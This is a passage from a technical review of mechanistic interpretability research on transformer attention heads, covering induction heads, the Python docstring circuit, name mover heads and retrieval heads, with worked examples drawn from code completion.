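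This change provides the one-token shift that normally requires a previous-token head. One-layer models with the change did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. These results support the two-head account, but larger models might also use other mechanisms.

The strongest evidence comes from ablations, in which the researchers set one head's output to zero at a time. In the main experiments, they kept all attention patterns fixed at those of the intact model. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. However, fixing the patterns hides the contribution of previous-token heads, which work by changing where induction heads attend. Removing any one of most other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more for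 the context to supply. This is a weakness of measuring learning as a difference.

Olsson and colleagues considered their ablations of small models with feed-forward networks only suggestive evidence that induction heads are the *main* mechanism. They ran no ablations on the full-scale models, so the evidence there is mainly correlational, and they saved only 14 or 15 copies of each model during training. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later ablated all the induction heads in larger models. On synthetic token sequences, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. Induction heads are clearly necessary for this task in the two smaller models, but the task is similar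 to the one used to define induction heads.

None of these results is specific to code. About 10% of the training data for the small models in the 2022 study was Python, and the full-scale models were trained on roughly the same mix. The averages therefore probably include some code, but Olsson and colleagues report no separate figures for it. They also trained a set of small models only on books and saw the same abrupt change, so induction heads can form without any code in training. Induction heads might matter even more in code, since identifiers recur so often there, but the study did not test this.

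### Similar rather than identical contexts

The n-gram cache needed an exact match, but Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models can also match similar contexts. They write this as $[A^*][B^*] \dots [A] \rightarrow [B]$, where $A^*$ resembles $A$ and $B^*$ resembles $B$.

The researchers' evidence was three heads in the 13-billion-parameter model, all of which also met the definition of an induction head when tested on random tokens. One copied repeated text literally. Another helped translate between English, French and German by attending to the word in the earlier sentence that was to be translated next. The researchers tested the third on synthetic lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head put about 65%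 of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, even when the words were different. These examples were hand-picked, and the researchers could not explain from the weights how the heads found their matches.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation for one such head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a production model from Anthropic. They described the residual stream in terms of *features*, directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. This let them split an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. In a literal induction head, the main pair would be "the current token is X" on the query side and "this token comes after X" on the key side.

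In a rhyming poem, the head they examined attended from the end of "gleam", a word that had not appeared before, to the line break after "dream". The main query feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main key feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit read a line break and promoted a line break, as in literal induction. So only the QK circuit was approximate, matching a sound instead of a token.

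On this account, the same two-head circuit can perform approximate induction, because the records it compares can become more abstract as earlier layers add information to the residual stream. In Haiku, Luger and colleagues found mostly literal copying in the early layers and more approximate matching in the middle ones, including heads that matched antonyms or corresponding positions in two lists. The induction score misses these matches because it counts only matches between identical tokens.

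Copying isn't always this literal. In translation, the token to write differs from the token the head attends to, so some component has to convert one into the other. The translation head in the 2022 study had a copying score of 0.20, compared with 0.89 for the literal copying head, and Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers processed its output further. Luger and colleagues analysed one pair of positions at a time, so their method can't show how a head selects among several candidate positions.

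For identifier reuse, approximate matching would help most when a programmer repeats a call but changes one argument. Suppose the example file continues like this:

```python
send_report(config, owner, retries=3)
send_report(config, label
```

The next token should be a comma. The only other `label` in the file comes before an equals sign, so exact matching on that token would wrongly predict an equals sign, or find no match if the tokenizer treats `label` with a leading space as a different token. A head that matched "second argument of `send_report`" would attend to the comma after `owner` and copy it. At the new comma, a match on the same kind of feature would favour `retries` over the other tokens that have followed a comma. Exact matching is then enough to produce `=` and `3`.

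Approximate matching can't supply the changed argument. Just after `send_report(config,` both kinds of match make `owner` more likely, because it came next last time, so some other part of the model has to make `label` more likely than `owner`. The idea that code models have a feature for "second argument of `send_report`" is also a guess, since the head that Luger and colleagues traced in detail matched rhymes.

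## The circuit that fills in argument names in Python docstrings, 2023

Plain induction works when a programmer repeats a name after the same token as last time, but names often appear in new places with different tokens around them. Heimersheim and Janiak (2023), in *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, worked out how a small model handles one such case, filling in argument names in a function's documentation. They found a *circuit*, a small set of heads and connections that accounts for a large part of one behaviour. Their prompts looked like Python code, with randomly chosen English words as names.

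### Three ways to predict the next argument

A *docstring* is text at the top of a Python function that explains what the function does. In one common style, each argument gets a line that starts with `:param` and the argument's name. Here is a constructed prompt of the kind used in the experiments:

```python
def send(self, host, port, owner, label, size, mode):
    """table river stone

    :param owner: green window
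    :param label: early music
    :param
```

The next token should be `size`, because it comes after `label` in the signature (the function's first line). A model could get there in at least three ways:

- **Matching:** find the last documented argument, `label`, in the signature and copy the argument after it.
- **Counting:** on the third `:param` line, copy the third argument.
- **Exclusion:** ignore the names that have already occurred twice and copy the earliest one left.

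Matching, counting and exclusion would all give `size` if the signature listed only `owner`, `label`, `size` and `mode`. On prompts like that, the model predicted the right argument about 75% of the time. With the extra arguments `host` and `port`, counting gives `owner` and exclusion gives `host`, so only matching still gives `size`.

On this harder version, the model chose the right argument in 56% of cases, compared with a chance rate of 17%, or about one in six. The model therefore does match arguments, but by a small margin. The logit difference between the right argument and the strongest wrong one averaged 0.5, which makes the right one about 1.6 times as probable.

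Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly certain that the model also counts lines to some degree, although a brief check suggested that its counting was less robust. The drop from 75% to 56% may occur because the model can no longer use its other methods, or because a docstring that skips the first two arguments is unusual. Either way, the circuit they traced explains only part of what the model does with an ordinary docstring.

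The model is tiny, with four attention layers, no feed-forward networks and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. Neel Nanda trained it on 22 billion tokens, about 4 billion of them Python. Heimersheim and Janiak found the task by searching the code data for predictions on which this model did much better than a similar three-layer model.

### What three changes to the prompt showed

The researchers traced the circuit using activation patching on batches of 50 prompts. They inserted activations from a changed prompt into a run on the original and checked whether the logit difference fell. They first patched the residual stream at each position between layers to find where the information was, then patched each head's output to find which head had moved it.

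The researchers changed the prompt in three ways, each removing one piece of information. The table gives the position where patching the residual stream hurt performance the most. Layer and head numbers start at zero, so the model's layers are 0 to 3, and head 1.4 is the fifth head in the second layer.

| Words changed | Before layer 1 | Before layer 2 | Before layer 3 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
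| `size` in the signature | `size` | `size` | `size` | last `param` |
| `owner` and `label` in the signature | `label` | the comma after `label` | `size` | last `param` |
| `owner` and `label` in the docstring | `label` in the docstring | last `param` | last `param` | last `param` |

Changing `size` removed the answer. The model relied on the position of `size` until layer 3, so a head in that layer must copy the name to the end of the prompt. Patching the heads identified two, 3.0 and 3.6. From the last `param`, they attend to all the argument names, but about twice as much to the correct one. Heimersheim and Janiak called them *argument mover heads*.

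The other two changes left the answer in place but removed information the model uses to find it. Changing the names in the signature showed that information about `label` moves right, first to the comma and then to `size`. Changing the names in the docstring showed that the same information moves from `label` to the last `param` in layer 1. The other documented argument, `owner`, had little effect in the signature and none in the docstring, so the model matches on one preceding argument rather than the whole list.

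The three changes left the `:param` markers and punctuation intact, so the experiments show how the model selects one argument name over another, but not how it predicts that an argument name should come next.

### How the heads find and copy the answer

Put together, the results give the following sequence:

1. In the signature, head 1.4 copies the identity of `label` to the comma after it.
2. Head 2.0 copies it from the comma to `size`. The residual stream at `size` now holds a record that the preceding argument was `label`.
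3. At the last `param`, head 1.4 works as an induction head. It attends to the token that followed the previous `param`, which is `label`, and writes the identity of `label` at the end of the prompt.
4. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 look for an argument whose record matches. They find `size` and raise its logit.

A simplified formula shows how the match works. Write $O_h$ for the OV matrix of head $h$ and $e$ for a token's embedding, and leave out normalisation and everything else in the residual stream. The relevant part of an argument mover's score for position $j$ in the signature is then

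$$s_j \approx (e_{\text{label}}\,O_{1.4})\;W_Q W_K^{\top}\;(e_{j-2}\,O_{1.4}\,O_{2.0})^{\top}$$

The first bracket comes from the docstring and the last one from the signature. The index is $j-2$ because a comma separates each argument from the next. With suitable weights, the score is large only when the token two places before $j$ is `label`. Earlier heads supply both the keys and the query here, whereas in the basic induction circuit an earlier head changes only the keys.

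The model uses induction only to retrieve `label`, which it then uses to look up the answer, `size`. Induction alone would get this prompt wrong, because the tokens that followed `param` earlier are `owner` and `label`, and an induction head would promote one of those. Matching a longer run of tokens or using an n-gram cache would also fail, because `size` follows a comma in the signature but `param` in the docstring.

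Step 3 also needs a previous-token head to record that `param` came before `label`. The three changes to the prompt left `param` alone, so they could not reveal that head. Heimersheim and Janiak ran a quick extra experiment replacing the earlier `param` and settled on head 0.2, with less confidence than for the other heads. In reply to a reader's question, they said they had at one point mistakenly replaced `param` with `arg` as if the two were equivalent, and only later realised that the model treats `param` specially.

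Two more heads help, including head 0.5, which mostly transforms the embedding of the token at its own position. Patching this head could change the logit difference by up to 1.1, but forcing it to attend only to the current token lowered the difference by less than 0.1. Later heads may therefore respond to the transformed embedding rather than the raw one that the eigenvalue test assumes.

Head 1.2 seems to keep the argument movers from attending to the docstring. They attend slightly to its `label`, which would make the model repeat an argument it has just documented. Head 1.2 responds to names that have occurred before, and changing how much it attends to the start of the prompt changes how much the argument movers attend to `label` in the docstring. The effect is small, about 0.12 in logit difference at the docstring positions.

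### One head with two roles

In this account, head 1.4 behaves like an induction head at `param` and like a previous-token head at the comma, though there it spreads its attention over the last few tokens.

To check that head 1.4 had distinct behaviours, the researchers wrote short prompts consisting of a special token, three random words, and the special token again. From the second special token, a pure induction head would attend to the first random word, and a pure previous-token head would attend to the last random word. With `param` as the special token, head 1.4 attended to the first random word. With a comma, it attended mostly to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. With most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended to the start of the prompt and apparently did nothing.

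The current token doesn't determine which role head 1.4 plays either. When the third word was an equals sign, the head attended from the second comma to the word after the first comma, as an induction head would. Heimersheim and Janiak believe this is useful for arguments with default values. In `port, size=None, mode`, a head at the second comma that attended only to the previous token would pick up `None`, but the argument recorded at `mode` should be `size`, the word after the first comma. They could not explain how the head switches between its roles.

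*Multi-function heads* like head 1.4 make it risky to name a head after what it does on one task. Ablating head 1.4 would damage both sides of the match at once, along with whatever else the head does in ordinary code. Such heads are probably common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* also raises the converse problem, that one computation may be spread over several heads. The two argument movers, which look much alike, may be an example.

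### How the model finds the latest docstring line

Step 3 doesn't explain why head 1.4 attends much more strongly to `label`, the more recent argument name, than to `owner`. `param` has occurred once before each name, so an induction head that matches only the current token should attend equally to both.

Which of the two names head 1.4 attends to more depends on the attention patterns of head 0.4 more than on the *positional embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token's place in the text. Heimersheim and Janiak found that head 1.4's attention barely changed when they swapped the positional embeddings of the two names, but shifted to favor the other name when they swapped head 0.4's attention patterns at the same two positions.

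Head 0.4 gets position from the *causal mask*, the rule that each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The head gives roughly the same score to every token it can see, so the softmax splits its attention about evenly among them. If the scores were exactly equal, each token would get

$$a_{ij} = \frac{1}{i}$$

where $i$ is the position the head is working at, counting from 1. At the 30th token, the marker at the start of the text would get 3.3% of the attention, and at the 40th only 2.5%. The head's output therefore contains less and less of that marker as the text goes on. Head 1.4 can use the amount as a rough measure of how far along each name is, and pick the later one.

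This mechanism doesn't depend on Python, and Nanda had seen a similar pattern in a model trained without positional embeddings. But choosing the latest of several matches is useful in code, where a token like `param`, a dot or an opening bracket may have occurred hundreds of times. The differences between neighbouring positions shrink quickly, however. Between the 3,000th and 3,010th token, the share would fall only from 0.0333% to 0.0332%, so in a long file a head would need some other way to tell two nearby lines apart.

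### Name movers in GPT-2 small

The argument movers resemble heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already found in GPT-2 small, a model of English prose. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how the model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the *indirect object*. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because any word other than the right name counted as a mistake.

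To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backward with *path patching*, which changes only what one head sends directly to another component. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads. The main steps are as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Two of them attend to the first "John", and two induction heads attend to the token after it.
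2. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, "John") pick up this information and add it to the queries of later heads. Those heads then attend less to "John".
3. Three *name mover heads*, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it.

To test the copying directly, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first layer, passed it through a name mover's OV circuit and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It appeared there more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

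Name movers and argument movers perform the same function at the end of their circuits, and both depend on earlier heads for a query that selects the right name. The prose circuit rules out the repeated name, which is the exclusion method from the docstring task, while the docstring circuit finds a particular name by what came before it. Both circuits use the output of an induction head to locate something rather than to predict the next token.

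Excluding repeated names works for a sentence with two names, but it would be a poor rule for code, where the right identifier has often occurred several times. The rule is fragile even in prose. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned "Mary" a second time, the model wrongly preferred "John" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" did not cause a similar rise in errors.

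The prose circuit also shows how hard it is to find every copying head. When the researchers disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called *backup name movers*, took over the copying. Two further heads consistently lowered the score of the name they attended to. *Talking Heads* (2024) used the model's weights to connect head 9.9 to a second circuit, which experiments on ordinary text tentatively linked to retrieving relevant information from the context.

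### How much the circuit explains

To test whether their heads were enough, Heimersheim and Janiak kept the outputs of eight of them (0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.2, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6) and replaced the outputs of all the others with ones from changed prompts. They then put some heads back. These are the results on the harder version of the task:

| Heads kept | Right argument chosen |
|---|---|
| all heads | 56% |
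| all except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |
| the eight heads of the circuit | 42% |
| those eight and 1.0 | 48% |
| those eight and 0.1, 1.0 and 2.3 | 58% |
| chance | 17% |

The eight heads recover 25 of the 39 percentage points that separate the full model's accuracy from chance. With three more heads, the circuit slightly outperforms the full model. This doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because the full model contains at least two heads that make this prediction worse. Without those heads, the full model reaches 72% accuracy, well above the eleven-head circuit.

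The circuit also looks better when judged by accuracy than by logit difference. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reports an average logit difference of 0.48 for the full model and −0.62 for the eight heads. The average can be negative even when accuracy is above chance, because the measure compares the correct argument with the strongest of several wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the 37 connections that Heimersheim and Janiak had proposed, the average fell to −1.6.

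Conmy and colleagues also searched for the circuit automatically, by working backward through the model and removing every connection that barely affected the output. Their program found heads 0.5, 1.4, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6, and also included head 1.0, whose role had been unclear. One run kept 98 of the model's 1,377 connections and reached a logit difference of 0.32. The search treated each head as a single unit across the whole prompt, so it could not have discovered the two roles of head 1.4. It was also not entirely independent, because Heimersheim was a coauthor and it used the same prompts.

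The evidence for which heads matter most is fairly strong, but the evidence for how they connect is weaker, and later tests fit this pattern. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) found that the hand-made docstring circuit, judged as a set of heads, reproduced the model's behaviour better than automatically discovered sets of the same size. But in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders allowed each head to act only at the positions named in the original account, and the scores dropped. They took this as a sign that the heads also do significant work at other positions.

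The scores also depend on how researchers remove the rest of the model. When Miller and colleagues cut individual connections, the docstring circuit did much better if they replaced the missing signals with averages than if they used signals from a changed prompt. Results also varied a lot between prompts. The prose circuit's score depended on the method too. Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit preserved 87% of the model's logit difference, but under one reasonable alternative method, the typical score was well over 100%.

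Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three stricter tests to the docstring circuit, checking whether it performs as well as the full model, whether removing it leaves the rest of the model with none of the relevant information, and whether every connection in it matters. The circuit passed only the third test, though the researchers could still remove a few connections without much effect. It was more faithful to the model than random circuits containing 30% of the model's connections, so it is far from arbitrary. The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests.

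### Larger models and ordinary code

No one appears to have traced this circuit in a full-size code model. The later tests on docstrings all reused the same four-layer model. Heimersheim and Janiak reported "some initial success" in finding similar circuits in three- and four-layer models with feed-forward networks, but these models are about as small as the original. They also found that a three-layer model with feed-forward networks could do the task. This fits the circuit, which needs only three layers of heads in sequence, and suggests that the original three-layer model failed because of its capacity or training. For the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of the next larger GPT-2 model. Only a few heads directly affected the answer in that model too, but some of them did not attend to either name.

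The random names help to isolate copying, because a model can't predict that `size` comes after `label` from having seen the pair in training. Names in real signatures are more predictable. After documenting `width`, a model may well predict `height` from its training, and the description of one argument may hint at the next. The circuit could therefore matter less in an ordinary project, where the model can predict names in other ways, or more in a project full of unusual names.

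Unusual names raise another difficulty because they can span several tokens, and the experiments used only single-token names. Suppose the last documented argument is `max_label`, which the tokenizer splits into `max` and `_label`. In the signature, the token just before the comma is `_label`, so head 1.4 would mainly pass information about that token to the next argument. In the docstring, the token just after `param` is `max`. The argument movers would then be comparing the end of the name with its beginning. Head 1.4 spreads its attention over several tokens, so enough information about `max` might reach the comma to produce a match, but the experiments did not test this.

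## Retrieval heads: copying from far back in the context, 2024–2026

In the docstring prompts, the signature was only a few dozen tokens from the argument the model had to fill in. In a large project, a function's definition may be tens of thousands of tokens before the call, and a head's attention is divided among far more positions. In the earlier arithmetic, a match score of 8.7 gave one position 86% of the attention in a file of 1,000 tokens. In 50,000 tokens of context, the score would have to be about 12.6 to give the same share.

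*Retrieval heads* are attention heads that, as the model writes an answer, attend to the part of a long context the answer comes from. Almost all the evidence on them comes from random strings or from English sentences hidden in English text, and very little comes from code.

### Planting a sentence and asking for it

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for these heads with the *needle-in-a-haystack* test in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. The tester hides a short sentence, the needle, in a long unrelated text and asks the model a question that only the needle answers. According to one needle, nothing in San Francisco beats having a sandwich in Dolores Park when the sun is out.

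For each token that the model wrote, the researchers checked where each head's strongest attention fell. If it fell on the same token in the needle, they counted the head as having copied that token. Write $k$ for the tokens of the needle and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copied. The head's *retrieval score* is then

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the needle is a function name, `apply_zkfc_ugi`, which the tokenizer splits into `apply`, `_zk`, `fc`, `_ugi`. The head attends most to the start of the file as the model writes `apply`, but as the model writes each of the other three tokens, the head attends most to that same token in the needle. The head has copied three of the four tokens, so its score is 0.75.

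Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 context lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in the text. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), 3–6% of heads passed, and between 45% and 73% scored zero.

The retrieval scores of attention heads in a base model and its later versions correlated at above 0.8, even for a version of Llama 2 trained further to read 80,000 tokens instead of 4,000. So the extended model used retrieval heads that the base model already had. A code model trained from a general one may well inherit its retrieval heads too, though the study included no code models.

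To test whether retrieval heads matter, Wu and colleagues masked them, starting with the highest-scoring ones. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on new needle tests. Masking the same number of random heads did much less damage. At first the models gave partial answers, such as naming the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, they made up fluent answers, such as going to the beach. The equivalent errors in code would be a truncated function name and a plausible one that doesn't exist.

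Masking retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference. Masking retrieval heads barely affected questions that the model answered from memory. This suggests that, in the running example, masking them would hurt a model that copies the method name `get` from the context more than one that recalls it from training.

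### Retrieval heads and induction heads

Researchers disagree about whether retrieval heads are just induction heads working over longer distances. Wu and colleagues were inspired by induction heads and noted that both search for information and repeat it. But they thought retrieval heads redirect information according to the context, while induction heads infer "programs". This distinction is hard to test because the usual definition of an induction head covers only matching and copying.

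In *RazorAttention*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2024) aimed to save memory, and they treated induction heads as one kind of retrieval head. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and with a long context these can take up more memory than the model itself. If only a few heads look far back, the others can do without most of their stored keys and values.

Tang and colleagues looked for the heads that need it by giving the model about 2,500 random tokens repeated four times. They measured each head's induction score, which is its attention to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, and its *echo score*, which is its attention to the earlier copy itself. In the running example, once the last line reads `zkfc_ugi.get`, an induction head attends to `_short` in line 4 and an *echo head* attends to the `get` just before it.

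The researchers kept the full store for the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores and the 1% with the highest echo scores. For the remaining heads, they kept the first four tokens, the most recent tokens (at least 4,000), and one averaged entry for everything in between. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 86.6% on the needle test with this setup, compared with 87.1% with nothing removed. It scored 69.5% when they kept the full store for the echo heads and only the top 5% of heads by induction score.

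Tang and colleagues could pick out heads that matter for answering questions by using random tokens and no question. This is decent evidence that the two kinds of head overlap. But Tang and colleagues protected about three times as large a share of heads as Wu and colleagues had identified, so their selection could contain most retrieval heads along with many others. Still, the choice of heads mattered, not just how many were protected. On an English question-answering test, the model scored 40.8% when every head kept only the last 4,000 tokens, 45.5% when the selected heads kept everything, and 40.7% when random heads did.

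Adding the 1% of echo heads clearly improved results on the needle test. Tang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may depend on echo heads. The standard induction circuit uses a previous-token head instead. The variant seen in GPT-2 does use an echo head, but it needs position information in the residual stream, and most of the models Tang and colleagues tested don't put it there. Echo heads may do something else, such as detecting that a name has occurred before, as some heads in the indirect-object circuit do.

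Tang and colleagues also report that compressing the store changed scores on LCC, a code-completion test, by less than one point in all four models. However, the unprotected heads kept at least 4,000 recent tokens, so compression would have removed nothing from a shorter file. The result is consistent with retrieval heads being important in code, but also with most of the useful names being nearby.

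In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) defines an induction head as one that responds to a repeated token, and a retrieval head as one that attends to a known target that answers a query, whether or not anything before the target matches. One head could fit both definitions, but doesn't have to.

Bayram's measurements during training offer some support for distinguishing retrieval heads from induction heads. In 45 saved copies of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, the number of retrieval heads stayed at around 100 until the model had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, then rose quickly to between 300 and 449. Induction heads had appeared after only 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. If retrieval heads were just induction heads, one would expect most of them to form early too. But the first saved copy had already trained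 on 84 billion tokens, so the original 100 could be induction heads. Bayram also counted only 87 retrieval heads in the released model, which makes it unclear how reliable these counts are.

The retrieval score can't distinguish a head that finds the function from one that only continues copying its name. A plain induction head would behave just like the head that scored 0.75 on `apply_zkfc_ugi`. Without a matching token before `apply`, it would miss that token, but it could then copy the rest. The longer the name, the closer such a head gets to a perfect score, even if another head found the function.

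The first token of a distant function's name would separate the two accounts better. Here is a constructed test:

```python
# Extend a controller's login.
def apply_zkfc_ugi(owner):
    ...

# End a controller's session.
def handle_config(owner):
    ...

# Thousands of lines later
def keep_alive(owner):
    # The login is about to expire, so extend it.
```

The next line should call `apply_zkfc_ugi`, which the file has not called before. `apply` follows `def` in the definition, but it follows a line break and spaces at the call. A head that needs an exact match on the preceding token therefore has no match that would make it attend to `apply` in the definition, while a head that matches on a function that extends a login does. The comments are above the definitions because the residual stream at `apply` can only hold information about earlier text.

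Swapping the first two comments changes which function is correct but leaves both names where they are. A head that follows the descriptions should then attend to `handle` instead of `apply`. One could also remove the heads with the highest induction scores, then measure the logit difference between `apply` and `handle` at the first token and the accuracy on the remaining tokens. If only the accuracy on the later tokens fell, the heads that find the function would be different from those that spell out its name.

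If both got worse, the most likely explanation would be that some induction heads also match on meaning, like the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matched rhymes. Retrieval heads would then be induction heads with a broader criterion for a match.

### Different heads for different tokens

An average over 600 tests doesn't show what happens at each token. Wu and colleagues saw that some heads copied a whole needle while others copied only a phrase such as "in Dolores Park". In their Llama 2 model with an 80,000-token context, 12 heads copied at least one token in every test, and weaker heads did so only in some tests.

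In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which heads met the copying criterion at each step. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a long random string of letters and digits. Such a string resembles an unfamiliar identifier more closely than an ordinary sentence does, because the model can't guess any part of it from the meaning.

In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of the model's 1,024 heads were active at a typical token, but 238 were active at least once. Lin and colleagues measured the overlap between the heads active at two consecutive tokens by dividing the number active at both by the number active at either. The overlap averaged 0.28, so two tokens with 13 active heads each would share about six. Across the five models tested, the average ranged from 0.28 to 0.51.

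Lin and colleagues then ran each step twice. In the first run they noted which heads were copying, and in the second they masked those heads and let the model choose the token again. Masking these active heads ruined performance on the needle test, while masking an equal number of heads with high average scores did much less damage. As the researchers masked more of the active heads, some of the heads with high average scores started copying in their place, but accuracy still fell from 100% to zero with 20 masked.

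The comparison somewhat favours the heads chosen step by step, because the researchers picked heads that were attending to the right token at that step. Removing them was bound to hurt more than removing heads that are useful on average. The experiment still shows that a fixed list of 20 or 50 heads leaves out many that matter at particular tokens. For a four-token name, researchers may need to test the heads separately at each token.

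Lin and colleagues also found that the model's final hidden state correlated with the pattern of active heads, at 0.97 for the same step and 0.92 for two steps later. They interpret this as a sign of internal planning. That seems premature, because their method selects the combination of measurements that correlates best, and copying the random string involves a long run of similar steps. The heads could be predictable because the model is still copying the same string.

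### Heads that find the answer without copying a token

The retrieval score doesn't count cases where a head attends to one token and promotes another. In the running example, a head at the final dot might attend to `LoginUser` in line 3 and raise the logit for `get`, because the model has learned that objects of this kind have such a method. The head would score zero for this *non-literal retrieval*, in which the model infers the answer from the context instead of copying a token it attends to.

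In code, the retrieval score can also miss ordinary copying, because a name may start with a different token after a space than after a bracket. A head that attends to one of these tokens and promotes the other has copied the name correctly, but the score counts this as a failure.

One remedy is to drop the requirement that the tokens match. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured how much attention a head pays to the relevant passages while the model reads the question, before it writes anything. If $q$ is the set of positions in the question and $D^*$ the set of positions in the relevant passages, the score is

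$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in D^*} a_{ij}$$

This score is the share of the head's attention that goes to the relevant passages, averaged over the tokens of the question.

Zhang and colleagues chose their *query-focused retrieval heads* using 70 questions about long chat histories. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 8 of the top 32 heads also ranked in the top 32 by the older score. Masking the new 32 made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the old 32 reduced performance much less, even though only the older method had used needle tests to choose its heads.

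The more realistic data accounted for only part of the gain. The researchers also used the heads' attention to pick out relevant passages in the chat histories. They found 81.5% of these passages with heads chosen by the older score, 83.4% with heads chosen by the new score from the same kind of needle test, and 85.6% with heads chosen from the chat questions.

All of these experiments used English. The score would need some adaptation for code, because code completion usually has no question. One could treat the unfinished line as the query, but most of the tokens in `label = zkfc_ugi.` do little to identify which definition the model needs.

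The query-focused score also measures only where a head attends. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, scored heads by what they write. Their method, LOCOS, starts from the direct effect on a logit described earlier and takes it one position at a time. For a correct answer token $y$, the contribution from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = a_j\,(x_j W_V W_O W_U)_y$$

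A head that puts only 8% of its attention on a position can have a much larger contribution than one that puts 30% there, because the contribution also depends on how strongly the output of the head's OV circuit promotes $y$. If a head writes nothing relevant to $y$, its contribution is about zero.

Some heads raise a token's logit wherever they attend, for instance because the token is common. To cancel this out, LOCOS subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length contributes. If the needle has $n$ of the $N$ tokens in the context, the score for one answer token is

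$$S = \sum_{j\, \in\, \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j\, \notin\, \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

Gema and colleagues give an example with invented numbers, in which a needle of 12 tokens sits in a context of 3,000. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in all. Twelve of those other tokens would contribute about 0.23 on average, and subtracting this from 4.7 gives the head a score of 4.47. LOCOS then averages this score over all the answer tokens in the trials that the model got mostly right.

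The researchers tested the method on NoLiMa, a benchmark of needle tests in which the model has to understand the needle to answer the question. The highest retrieval score of any head fell from 0.97 on ordinary needle tests to 0.03 on these. Gema and colleagues ablated heads by replacing each head's query with its average query, so that its attention no longer depended on the current text. They measured the answers with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the correct answer appears in the right order. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all heads intact. The table gives its score after ablation:

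| How the researchers chose the heads | 5 heads removed | 50 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score from ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score from NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Removing random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Removing the 50 LOCOS heads didn't break the model in general, since it named a city's country, answered common factual questions and did simple sums about as well as before.

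LOCOS picks heads that raise the correct answer's logit, so testing it by removing those heads may be circular, since their removal will lower the logit almost by definition. To check this, Gema and colleagues removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as raising the correct logit mainly from text outside the needle. Performance stayed close to the baseline. The check is useful but not conclusive, because a head that reads the needle and lowers the correct logit also gets a negative score. The bottom 50 may include some of these heads, and removing them could hide the damage from removing the others.

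Another control kept the subtraction but replaced each contribution $\phi_j$ with the plain attention weight. On Qwen3-8B, removing 50 heads chosen this way left a score of 0.148, compared with 0.000 for LOCOS. Much of the improvement over the older scoring method therefore came from comparing the needle with other text and dropping the exact-match rule. Measuring what the heads write clearly helped further on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, but made little difference on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

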